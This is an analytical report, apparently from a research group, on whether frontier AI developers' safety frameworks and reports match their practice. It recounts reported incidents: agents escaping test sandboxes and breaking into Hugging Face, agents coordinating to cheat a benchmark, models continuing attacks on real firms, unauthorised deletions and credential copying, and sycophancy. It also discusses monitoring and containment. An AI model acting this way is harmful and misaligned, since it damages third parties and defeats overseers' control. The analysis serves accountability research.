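Other parts of the policy became more demanding. Anthropic now has to publish a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the overall risk and explains why the benefits justify it. If a report covers a highly capable model and the public version leaves out too much for readers to judge the conclusions, at least one outside reviewer must see the fuller version and comment on it publicly. Anthropic must also either keep its safeguards as described in a Risk Report or report noteworthy changes, which makes it responsible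 for saying when its practice diverges from its documents. A transparency score would go up after these changes because Anthropic promises to disclose more about its risks, even though it now promises less about what it will do if they are high.

FLI's reviewers said that other companies had weakened their commitments too: OpenAI's updated framework leaves room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, Google DeepMind had in effect voided its earlier pause commitments, and Meta had backslid. As Axios pointed out, FLI has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and several of its reviewers share its concerns. This might affect how harshly they judge the changes.

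None of these revisions was a breach, but a company that rewrites each rule before it applies will never break one, so a record of breaches is a poor measure of reliability. Revision is normal in such a young field, and METR lists plans for updating the policy among the common elements of frameworks. But most readers will struggle to tell whether a change strengthens or weakens a policy unless the company explains it. Anthropic's changelog lists nine versions, five of them from 2026. In May 2025, Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers that its security standard had to stop. In April 2026, it gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps to oversee the company, the power to demand an outside review of a Risk Report.

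Anthropic's revised policy makes weaker, less reassuring commitments than the old one, but it may be a better guide to the company's behaviour. If Anthropic would never have paused alone while a rival moved ahead, the old policy gave readers a false picture of its intentions and the new one describes them more accurately.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic did hold back some of their work.

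| Date | Decision | What came before it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | OpenAI rated Astra "Critical" for hacking, which required stronger safeguards | Evaluations against a written threshold |
| After 20 September | OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days | A model in training got around its network restrictions |
| 28 September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal tests and researchers' concerns |
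| 5 November | OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber only to vetted customers | A "Critical" rating |
| 30 November | Anthropic announced a delay of at least six weeks in training its next model and paused general releases of new frontier models | No specific incident, according to Anthropic |

The September rating is the best example of a written rule affecting conduct. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* defines the threshold as the ability to find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and it concludes that Astra has this ability. OpenAI was rewriting its framework at the time because its models had broken into Hugging Face in July, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company could have raised the threshold above Astra's abilities, but two weeks later it announced that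 Astra had crossed it. Constantin also reports that OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, which suggests that the monitoring is not just for appearances.

The rating made less difference to who could use the cyber models. According to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*, OpenAI offered the new model to selected customers in its programme for authorised security work and planned to extend it to all approved customers within weeks. On the same day, it gave everyone in the programme the older GPT-5.6 Cyber, which it had rated only "High". The higher rating seems to have meant a slower rollout of GPT-6 Cyber to much the same group of people.

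An incident caused the 11-day stop. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that the model had exploited a misconfiguration to get limited internet access. OpenAI described the incident and its new protections in November, in *Managing frontier AI risk*. By then it had cut its frontier training environments off from the live internet and built a system that can halt further output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop command. It said the July break-in had shown that sandboxes alone could not contain highly capable models. OpenAI changed its practice because something went wrong, and it documented the change afterwards.

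OpenAI's shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra is harder to classify. The model fell short of an internal bar, and KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* says that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced concerns. OpenAI therefore tested the model and acted on the result, but because the bar wasn't public, an outsider who had read everything the company published could not have predicted the decision. Outsiders also can't tell how much the bar was based on OpenAI's framework and how much it was a response to a summer of embarrassing incidents. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later.

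The timing doesn't show whether frameworks or incidents led to these decisions. Anthropic had a framework for almost three years before the July break-in, and all the decisions in the table came after the break-in, so incidents seem the more likely cause. But models reached some of the most serious written thresholds only in 2026, so even a perfectly followed framework might have led to few pauses before then. Frameworks could also help indirectly, because a company that has hired people to run tests and made someone responsible for approving launches is better placed to notice a problem and stop, even if no rule covers it.

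### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January. Amodei wrote in his essay that the purpose was "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety". Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also reports that the company is moving technical staff to safety and security projects, building computing systems that better protect its models from theft, and introducing a 14-day wait before it uses a newly trained model to research future ones.

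The written policy may have contributed. Earlier in November, Anthropic had told investors that it had met the threshold for automated AI research. Its plans for that level include ambitious security projects and closer monitoring of its own AI development, and its use of the six weeks overlaps with those plans.

But the policy doesn't seem to have required a delay. It called for one only if Anthropic had a clear lead or strong evidence that all its relevant competitors were safe. Anthropic probably didn't have a clear lead, since OpenAI had just put GPT-6.2 Astra in one of its own high tiers for AI self-improvement. The delay fits better with a sentence outside the formal commitments, where Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases too. Most critics would call such a sentence worthless, and SaferAI's method gives little credit for discretionary wording, but in this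 case Anthropic did more than it had firmly promised.

It did so under some pressure. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) notes mounting criticism from the AI safety community, which Anthropic once counted as its closest ally. After reviewing Anthropic's internal data and interviewing staff, METR had also recently estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had a year earlier.

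It is also uncertain how much the company lost by delaying. Amodei described six weeks as substantial in such a close race, and he argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission. But the company's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. Share prices can move for many reasons in a single day, so the rise doesn't show that the delay was profitable, though it weakens the assumption that investors always punish caution. Zvi writes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing even when it hurts the company in the near term, sometimes doesn't, and sometimes has its hand forced in ways that aren't obvious.

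### Are stated commitments an unreliable proxy?

FLI concluded in July 2026 that stated commitments are "an unreliable proxy for actual safety practice". Its evidence was that leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had made reassuring public statements that didn't match their companies' commercial conduct or their positions on legislation. This is a good reason to distrust interviews, but it is weak evidence of whether companies follow their frameworks.

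The Future of Life Institute had made a similar claim in December 2025, when its reviewers described a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices. Their examples were a lack of independent oversight, thresholds that nobody can measure, and vague triggers for safeguards. Some of these are faults in the frameworks, and a company with a vague framework may still be following it faithfully.

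The cases here partly support FLI's claim. The six companies' failure to publish the frameworks they promised supports it, as do xAI's missing model card and, at least at Meta, the whistleblowing records. The withdrawn pause pledges are the strongest support, because anyone who relied on them in 2025 would have been wrong about what the companies were still committed to a year later.

OpenAI did apply its Critical threshold when Astra reached it. Anthropic also met a dated goal. In February 2026 it said, with only "moderate confidence", that by January 2027 it would have an internal method for finding jailbreaks at least as good as all the participants in its bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for finding weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* lists the goal as completed on 6 October, after a comparison with bounties on its biological weapons filters, though Anthropic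 judged its own success. Both companies have also begun to let outside evaluators work inside them. Anthropic had committed to this in September, and OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors.

The commitments that companies kept were mostly specific and due soon, and keeping them didn't require letting a rival get ahead. The pledges to pause were open-ended, and keeping them could have put a company behind its rivals. This is only a rough pattern, because there are so few cases and companies are more likely to announce the goals they meet. But it suggests that a reader should trust a promise to run a named test by a certain date more than a promise to stop if things get dangerous.

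A company can also do more than it has committed to in writing. FLI reports that in early 2026 developers judged some models too consequential to release without robust restrictions. Its main example is Anthropic's Mythos, because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Yet the July version of Anthropic's policy doesn't include hacking among its capability thresholds, so a reader who relied on those thresholds alone would underestimate how cautious the company has been about it.

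Anthropic's delay will soon provide another case. Amodei said the company will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January, but he gave no measurable standard for that progress. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) reports that the company also plans to publish a policy on the pace of AI development that month. If the policy includes a threshold and a test, outsiders can check the next decision against it.

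## Well-documented releases that were later found wanting

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed nine days apart that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during hacking tests. Both companies disclose more about safety than most of their rivals, and each had published a long safety report that summer on one of the models involved. A detailed report can be accurate and still leave out the problem that later causes a failure. These two reports described the models' unwanted behaviour fairly well, but the failures came largely from how the companies ran and monitored their tests, and neither report has a section on that.

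### Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic judged in its 9 June report on Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that the risk of significant harm from misaligned actions by its models was "very low", though higher than before Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had originally written "low" in the summary and corrected it on 25 June to match the detailed chapter.

The report disclosed that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to finish a task. Analysis of its internal workings indicated that it registered these actions as transgressive while taking them. In a trial by Anthropic's staff, it got round restrictions about as often as Mythos Preview had, and the company's monitoring found no overtly malicious actions. On hacking, Anthropic called Mythos 5 the strongest model it had ever evaluated, but placed it in the lower of its two risk tiers. The higher tier is for models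 that can run whole operations on their own and develop new methods of attack.

Seven weeks later, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Mythos 5, the older Claude Opus 4.7 and an internal research model had each gained access to a real organisation's systems. The models were doing exercises in which they had to break into a fictional company's network and retrieve a hidden piece of information. Anthropic had told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside company that provided the test environments. The earliest incidents date to April.

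Opus 4.7 did the most serious damage. In four separate runs, it attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, took credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four, it eventually wrote in its reasoning that the company was real, but continued the attack. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials from that system to get further into the company's infrastructure. The internal research model broke into one organisation's application but stopped once it found evidence that the target was real.

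Anthropic found the incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs. It started on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, and had identified all three by the next day. Anthropic had been able to reach two of the three organisations by the time it published, and neither had noticed anything.

The June report didn't mention the breaches because Anthropic didn't know about them, although at least one had happened more than a month earlier. Anthropic gave no date for the Mythos 5 run, so it may have happened before or after the report. Not knowing is a reasonable excuse for the report's writers, but less so for the company, since finding the breaches took about a day once somebody looked. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular could have checked the internet connections beforehand, monitored the tests as they ran and read the records more thoroughly.

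The report's section on hacking ability describes five sets of tests, none of them by Irregular, so a reader could not have learned from it that these exercises existed or that they had gone wrong. Seeing Irregular's name would not have helped much. Irregular also tested GPT-5.6 for OpenAI, and OpenAI's report gives the results in some detail, but test results don't show whether the environment was sealed.

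It's harder to say whether "very low" was wrong. Anthropic considers the breaches more an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models were doing what the exercise asked under a false belief about where they were. This is partly convincing, but Opus 4.7 kept going after it no longer held that belief, and Anthropic concedes that the lengths Mythos 5 went to "fall short of ideal behavior". The breaches don't refute the estimate, since the damage was small compared with the catastrophes it is mainly about, but they weaken the case for it. Anthropic's confidence rested partly on seeing little new or frequent misbehaviour in internal use, and some of the worst misbehaviour was in records it hadn't checked.

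The report did discuss at length how models recognise tests. The usual worry is that a model behaves well because it suspects it is being tested, but Mythos 5 misbehaved because it thought it was in a test. Early in the run, it wrote in its reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay", but it then concluded that the environment was staged, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. Three weeks before Anthropic's disclosure, OpenAI had warned in its report on GPT-5.6 that a model may be careless because it mistakenly believes it is in a toy environment.

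### OpenAI before the Hugging Face break-in

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card*, dated 9 July 2026, covers three models, of which GPT-5.6 Sol is the most capable. OpenAI placed all three in the High tier for hacking, below Critical, and wrote that in its tests Sol and the mid-sized model, Terra, were "unable to carry out autonomous, end-to-end attacks against hardened targets".

OpenAI also reported that GPT-5.6 went beyond what users intended more often than GPT-5.5 did, though still rarely. In one example, Sol couldn't find three virtual machines that a user had asked it to delete, so it cleaned out three others without asking. In another, it searched for stored login credentials and copied them between machines to keep a job running, which nobody had authorised. From the report, thezvi concluded that Sol had an "overeager willingness to blow past user restrictions". He wanted the fuller alignment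 analysis that Anthropic provides, but the report did contain the main warning.

Two days after the date on the report, AI agents running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes the preceding two months in detail. The table compares that account with what OpenAI was telling the public at the time.

| Date (2026) | Inside OpenAI | Published by OpenAI |
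|---|---|---|
| 12–13 May | Agents in training start leaving notes for each other on an internal service | – |
| About 26 May | Agents get unauthorised internet access, and an internal team sees some of it | – |
| 27 June | A security alert leads to a hacking test, but on-call staff advise that it needn't stop | – |
| 5 July | Staff find that agents have taken administrator control of the service, and shut it down | – |
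| 7 July | Hacking tests resume | – |
| 8–9 July | Agents reach the internet again by a different route | Safety report on GPT-5.6 |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | – |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in | Post on models that work for long periods |
| 21 July | – | First statement on the break-in |
| 26 August | – | Technical report |

The agents were working on ExploitGym, which tests whether models can turn known software flaws into working attacks, and went looking for material that would help them pass. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports what Greenblatt and two METR researchers found: about 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed environment, used an unsanctioned message board. They worked out a general way to cheat on the test within four hours, then spent days trying to get the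 scoring system to accept it. At Hugging Face, according to OpenAI, agents ran code on 41 production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI got in touch the next day as a customer, to ask whether its own data was affected. On 19 July a separate alert led OpenAI's staff to investigate its agents, and they found Hugging Face credentials among the files the agents had left behind. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel the credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

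The claim about hardened targets may have been true of GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI tested it, although the incident seems to contradict this claim more than the others. OpenAI wrote in August that the incident showed autonomous agents can "successfully attack hardened production environments", but an internal research model, trained to be persistent and to collaborate with other agents, carried out most of the attack. One Sol agent got code to run on a Hugging Face machine by repeating a technique another agent had already used, but Hugging Face's systems blocked its attempts to get much further. None of the hacking tests in the GPT-5.6 report resembles a thousand agents sharing stolen credentials.

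A reader who relied on it to judge what OpenAI's AI could do in July would still have been badly misled. A safety report describes a model that a company is releasing, and OpenAI never intended to release the model that led the break-in. This greatly limits safety reports as evidence of practice, because a developer's most capable or least tested models may be ones that only its own staff use.

The report also omits information that some OpenAI staff had and that would have made it more useful to the public. It includes GPT-5.6's results on ExploitGym. Four days before the report's date, staff had found that agents taking that same test had seized control of an internal service. OpenAI doesn't mention this in its description of the test, its account of how GPT-5.6 behaved in internal use, or its opening list of the six most important things to know. The omission may not have been deliberate.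 Another model was involved, and OpenAI had finished much of the report earlier, since it records a correction from 27 June. The people in the company who most needed the information were the managers responsible for responding to incidents, and OpenAI says they hadn't grasped the significance of the agents' messages.

On 20 July, the day OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face, it published *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). The post described an internal model, built to work for long periods, that had spent an hour finding a way round its restrictions to post a result on a public website. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this kind of behaviour. The company had suspended access to the model and designed new tests and monitoring before letting staff use it again. It reported no serious circumvention of the safeguards in the several weeks since. OpenAI didn't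 say whether this was the model behind the break-in. If it wasn't, the post could be entirely accurate and still leave readers far too reassured.

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes OpenAI as missing several warning signs and failing to act on them. OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. According to CyberScoop, OpenAI also concluded that the incident was as much an alignment failure as a security failure. Anthropic described its own incidents as mainly operational. The incidents did differ, since OpenAI's agents broke out through an unknown flaw while Anthropic's models used a connection that someone had left open. But each company classified its own failure, and that classification affects whether its earlier statements about alignment look mistaken.

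### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered its users. It praised bad ideas, and it could also validate doubts, fuel anger and encourage impulsive decisions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later.

GPT-4o had a substantial safety report, but it was from August 2024 and dealt largely with the risks of the model's new voice features. OpenAI published only brief release notes for the update, not a new safety report. However, its Model Spec, a document describing how it wanted its models to behave, already included an instruction not to be sycophantic.

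Users noticed the problem almost at once and posted many examples on social media. In May 2025 OpenAI explained what had gone wrong in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The new version had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway, which it later called the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy, although its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI thought a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed by weakening another signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

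The 2024 report described a different version of the model and made no promise about flattery, so it was not wrong, but it had become outdated with no notice to readers. The Model Spec correctly identified sycophancy as a danger, but OpenAI had no test of whether the model followed that part of it. An outsider who read every published document could have learned that OpenAI cared about sycophancy, but would have had no reason to suspect that nobody was checking for it before launch.

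### How the failures became public

In these cases, no company found and disclosed the failure entirely on its own initiative. ChatGPT's users spotted the flattery. Hugging Face's staff caught OpenAI's agents, although an alert from OpenAI's own monitoring would probably have led the company to discover the break-in a few days later. Anthropic found its own breaches, but only after learning from OpenAI's statement what to look for.

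Similar failures during testing at Meta and Google also became public in 2026. Journalists reported Google's case before the company confirmed it.

How a failure becomes public affects what outsiders can infer about the company. Anthropic's breaches might still be secret if Hugging Face hadn't noticed OpenAI's agents. Neither the security company whose credentials Mythos 5 took, which scans software for malware, nor the other organisation that Anthropic reached had detected its intruder. Outsiders can't rely on victims to report such incidents, so they depend on the developer to look for them.

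### Detection bias

If some developers look harder for failures than others and publish more of what they find, they will also have more known failures. This detection bias can be strong enough to make a safer developer look worse than a less safe one.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in which a model breaks into a real system | 10 | 40 |
| Share of runs that staff review afterwards | 80% | 5% |
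| Break-ins found | 8 | 2 |
| Break-ins disclosed | 8 | 1 |

Company A's containment fails a quarter as often as Company B's, and A reviews 16 times as many runs and discloses every failure it finds. A announces eight failures and B announces one, so anyone who counts announcements will probably conclude that A is careless.

Knowing what share of its runs each company reviewed would help a lot. Dividing the disclosed break-ins by that share gives an estimate of 10 for A, which is correct, and 20 for B, which is half the true figure because B disclosed only one of the two it found. The estimates still rank the companies correctly. The calculation can't correct for a company that reviews nothing, because that company will have no failures to disclose.

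Anthropic published both the number of runs it had reviewed (141,006) and the number that went wrong (six), a rate of about one in 23,500. A company that had reviewed 1,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of finding any of the six, and it would have had to review about 15,400 for an even chance. So a developer's statement that it checked a sample of its tests and found no breaches is weak evidence unless it also gives the sample size.

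The companies also differ in how many chances they have to fail. A company could avoid this kind of embarrassment by doing less safety work, since a model can't escape from a hacking test that its developer never runs. OpenAI and Anthropic switch off some safeguards for such tests, which helps reveal what the models can do but makes an escape more dangerous. Developers with weaker models also face less risk, because those models are less able to break out.

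Detection bias matters most, though, for failures that only the developer can see, such as a breach that the victim never notices, and much less for failures that other people would find anyway. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and they would have noticed the flattery however little OpenAI had published about its testing. Hugging Face also detected the break-in without depending on OpenAI's openness. Comparisons between developers would be fairer if they counted only failures that outsiders discovered, although well-known companies would still look worse because more people use and watch their products.

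### Is disclosing a failure a sign of good practice?

A defender of Anthropic or OpenAI could say that these cases support the link between documentation and practice, because both companies published long accounts of failures that careless companies would have hidden. Anthropic told two organisations about intrusions they hadn't noticed and concluded, among other things, that other developers should review their own tests. OpenAI let outside researchers examine what had happened, and both companies later held back some of their work.

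This argument is stronger for Anthropic than for OpenAI. A disclosure reveals most about a company when the company could easily have kept quiet. Suppose 80% of careful companies and 20% of careless ones would disclose a failure that nobody else knew about. Someone who thought a company equally likely to be careful or careless should, after the disclosure, put the chance that it is careful at 80%. If the victim has evidence pointing to the company, the truth is likely to come out anyway, so perhaps 95% of careful companies and 80% of careless ones would disclose. Disclosure then raises the chance that the company is careful only from 50% to about 54%. These percentages are invented, but Anthropic's position was much closer to the first case. By the time OpenAI made its announcement, Hugging Face's own investigation had found the address of one of OpenAI's internal services.

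Even so, Anthropic was under some pressure to disclose. OpenAI's disclosure had made it likely that journalists and governments would ask other developers whether the same thing had happened to them. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (2026) and other coverage presented the two disclosures together, and a company caught concealing such breaches that month would have looked terrible.

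OpenAI's technical report has 37 pages and includes facts that don't flatter the company, such as the decision on 27 June to let the test continue, but the outside investigation was limited. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) state in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that OpenAI redacted nothing important to their conclusions beyond what they note in the text. But OpenAI set the period they were to examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives this as 7 to 13 July, while the web version of the investigation lists dates from 26 June. Both periods exclude the events of May, which an investigator would examine to find out why OpenAI hadn't acted sooner.

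A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the investigation accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking full credit for an independent inquiry. The commenter wanted companies to give investigators editorial independence and the kind of access that US transport accident investigators have, and suggested that the law should require this if companies don't. The complaint about credit is a little unfair, since six days of access is more than most developers have ever given anyone after an incident, but the wider case for access and independence is sound. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to be able to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and judge whether the developer's planned fixes would work. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months.

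A good disclosure is also evidence about only one part of a company's practice. Anthropic's conduct in late July shows that it can investigate quickly and disclose unwelcome findings, but by its own account it wasn't containing its tests properly in April. Anyone judging a developer by these documents should credit how it handled the failure and still count the failure against it.

Disclosure can also improve safety practice, whatever it reveals about the company that makes it. In one of the clearest examples, the improvement happened at a competitor. OpenAI's statement led directly to Anthropic's review, through which two organisations learned that someone had been in their systems.

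### What cases chosen for their failures can show

These cases were chosen because something went wrong after a company had published a lot, so they can't show how often that happens. To find out whether better-documented models fail less, a researcher would need to count the failures and non-failures among both well-documented and poorly documented models. The cases above contribute only to the count of well-documented models that failed. The number of poorly documented models that didn't fail would be especially hard to obtain, because a model with no known failures may just be one that nobody has checked.

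The law firm Lowenstein Sandler made a similar point after Anthropic's announcement, advising clients that two disclosures in nine days show that the risk is real but don't establish a pattern across the industry. In Anthropic's own three incidents, only the newest of the three models stopped on its own once the evidence showed that its target was real. This might suggest that newer models behave better, but Anthropic noted that the comparison wasn't controlled and that it would need more tests to be confident.

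A few cases are enough to show that a long, candid report does not guarantee competent testing. Anthropic's June report fit that description, yet the developer's tests had let a model into a real company's database. Such cases can also show where to look for the next gap. Safety reports could state how a developer seals off its test environments, what share of test records it reviews, and whether any model, released or not, has escaped since the last report. Anthropic's September report disclosed one such escape, in which Mythos 5.1 exploited a sandbox flaw. The disclosure makes that report look worse than the June report on this point, although readers learned more from it.

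Systematic reviews would help answer this question more than further case studies would. If every large developer searched its past tests as Anthropic did and published how many runs it checked and how many went wrong, outsiders could compare failure rates instead of the number of announcements. They would have to trust the developers' searches unless an outside body repeated some of them on a random sample of the records. If failures were as rare as Anthropic's, that sample would need many thousands of runs.

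## Careful practice that goes unpublished and what silence shows

A short safety report doesn't prove that a company's safety practice is bad. Companies do some careful work that they never describe in public, often for good reasons, but a careless company can give the same reasons for its silence.

### Why a careful developer might publish little

A company that explained exactly how it protects its servers would help people trying to break into them. This probably helps explain the gap the Future of Life Institute found in companies' disclosures about protecting their models from theft.

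The companies' pledges allow for some secrecy. At the 2024 Seoul summit, Google and others promised to be open about how they evaluate risks, except where openness would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit. Nolan and Kahn (2025), in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*, point out that companies are still supposed to share the withheld details with their home governments. An American company could therefore keep the promise by telling its government a great deal and the public much less.

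Publishing can also create legal risk. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers said they withheld some facts about training data because of that risk. Similar worries could discourage a company from publishing safety tests. FLI describes a growing number of wrongful-death claims against companies including OpenAI and Google over chatbots that allegedly encouraged or affirmed self-harm. If a company had published a test in which its chatbot handled such conversations badly, plaintiffs would quote the result.

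Governments may react to bad news too. In June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 suspended within days of its release, citing national security. FLI doesn't suggest that Anthropic's safety report caused this, but another developer could easily conclude that disclosing how dangerous its model would be without safeguards is unwise.

Developers also withhold information for more mundane reasons. They told Bommasani's team that they had to consult lawyers, engineers, product managers and executives before releasing information, which was a serious obstacle in large companies. Some wanted to protect trade secrets. Some said they were much more open with their customers than they could be in public, and an outsider would see only the public silence.

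A company may also decide that a model doesn't need a report. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1 because the company considered it "not a frontier model". OpenAI's reasoning models did better than GPT-4.1 on many benchmarks.

Reporting norms also differ between countries. American and European companies have mostly governed themselves voluntarily and published documents to show that they do. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require many providers of public chatbots to carry out security assessments and register with regulators, so some of the evidence goes to the government instead of the public. FLI briefs its reviewers on Chinese regulation so that they don't judge Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai by Western assumptions. It still concludes that these companies' ratings largely reflect their regulatory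 environment rather than their own safety leadership.

These reasons explain why a report has gaps much better than they explain why there is no report. Few of them would stop a company from stating which risks it tested for, when it ran the tests and which outsiders took part.

### What developers revealed in 2024

The best evidence that developers know more than they publish comes from the 2024 edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index. The first edition, in 2023, scored developers only on public information. The 2024 edition asked developers to report on the same 100 indicators, and 14 did. They released previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each, which raised the average score by 14.2 points.

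Most of this information had little to do with safety practice. The table divides the 233 new disclosures by subject.

| Subject | New disclosures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| How the developer built the model (data, labour, computing power, methods) | 86 | 37% |
| Distribution, user feedback and effects on society | 37 | 16% |
| Rules on how people may use the model | 24 | 10% |
| Risks and mitigations | 21 | 9% |
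| The model's capabilities, basic properties and access to it | 13 | 6% |
| Other subjects | 52 | 22% |

On average, each developer disclosed only 1.5 new things about risks and mitigations, or 3.2 if rules on use count as safety practice. Some of the 52 other disclosures probably concerned safety too, since the remaining subjects include policies on how models should behave. But many of the new facts don't help anyone judge how careful a developer is. Writer, for example, disclosed that it had trained its models on 1,024 chips for 74 days. The largest group of disclosures was about labour, and in much of it companies were clarifying that they hired no outside workers to prepare training data.

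A few disclosures did describe safeguards. Amazon explained how it detects abuse by customers and when it may suspend them. OpenAI added only that it had withdrawn a tool for detecting machine-generated text because the tool wasn't accurate enough.

Bommasani and colleagues also found that the remaining gaps had different causes. When developers cited legal risks or trade secrets, they generally had the information and chose to withhold it. In other cases they didn't have it, and producing it would have been expensive. An outsider who sees only that the information is missing can't tell which case applies.

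Disclosures were missing most often where the work was hardest. Twelve of the 14 developers described their models' risks, but only five disclosed an evaluation of unintentional harm, such as bias, and only four an evaluation of intentional harm, such as disinformation. The researchers had invited the companies to disclose whatever they had, and doing so would raise their scores. Some of the ten that disclosed no evaluation of intentional harm may have kept results private, but several probably had none.

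FLI's 2026 survey also revealed unpublished practices, including details of whistleblowing policies at Meta and Google DeepMind. But refusing to take part in such surveys and indexes isn't a reliable sign of carelessness. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists the companies that did not write their own reports for the 2025 index: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. FLI gave Anthropic its best safety grade and gave xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral its three worst.

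### Three reports that came late

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and offered it to all its free users within days, but published no safety report with it. On 2 April the company told Fortune that it had tested the model before release. A day later, its head of product for Gemini told TechCrunch that there was no report because the release was "experimental".

Google published its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) on 16 April and promised in it that separate reports on dangerous capabilities would follow. A governance expert quoted in Kahn and Nolan's *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro* (2025) called the card "meager". On 28 April Google added a 17-page document with details of specific evaluations. In a longer technical report published in late June, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google concluded that the model had reached none of the critical capability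 levels in its safety framework. At these levels, a model may pose a significant risk of severe harm without extra protection.

Google had therefore probably done much of the testing before outsiders could read about it, though the evidence for that timing comes mostly from Google itself. It could have published at least a summary at launch. OpenAI made a similar choice that February with its Deep Research tool, publishing the safety report 22 days after the release.

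Google's silence about government testing of the model turned out differently. In April, it did not tell Fortune whether the British or American government institutes had tested the model. In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google then told TIME that it had given the UK's AI Security Institute access to the model only after releasing it. It also named three other outside testers: Apollo Research, Dreadnode and Vaultis.

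Google maintained that it had kept its commitments. It has a case, because the passages Nolan and Kahn quote don't say how soon a company must publish. But anyone who took Google's silence about government testing as a bad sign would have been right, since the institute's findings couldn't have affected a launch that had already happened.

DeepSeek took much longer to publish its safety tests. It released R1 in January 2025 with a paper that had almost nothing on safety. In September, *Nature* published a peer-reviewed version with a substantial safety section, which DeepSeek had added after reviewers asked for more information. DeepSeek rated the model's safety as moderate on its own, comparable to an early version of GPT-4o, and better when combined with the company's separate risk control system.

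This shows that DeepSeek could test its model's safety, but not that it did so before the release, because it may have run some of the tests only when the reviewers asked. Anyone who downloads R1 can also run it without the separate system. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested a later version of R1 in 2025. With a common jailbreak, the model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models tested. An American agency isn't a neutral judge of a Chinese competitor, but the gap is very large.

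xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a safety report. Dan Hendrycks, who advises the company on safety, said that month that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results at the time. TIME still described the report as missing on 29 August, although xAI's model card bears the date 20 August. The card covers refusals of harmful requests, honesty, and tests of knowledge and skill in biology, chemistry and hacking. Hendrycks was apparently right that xAI had done some testing. The hacking results, however, were the ones that exceeded the thresholds in xAI's draft framework.

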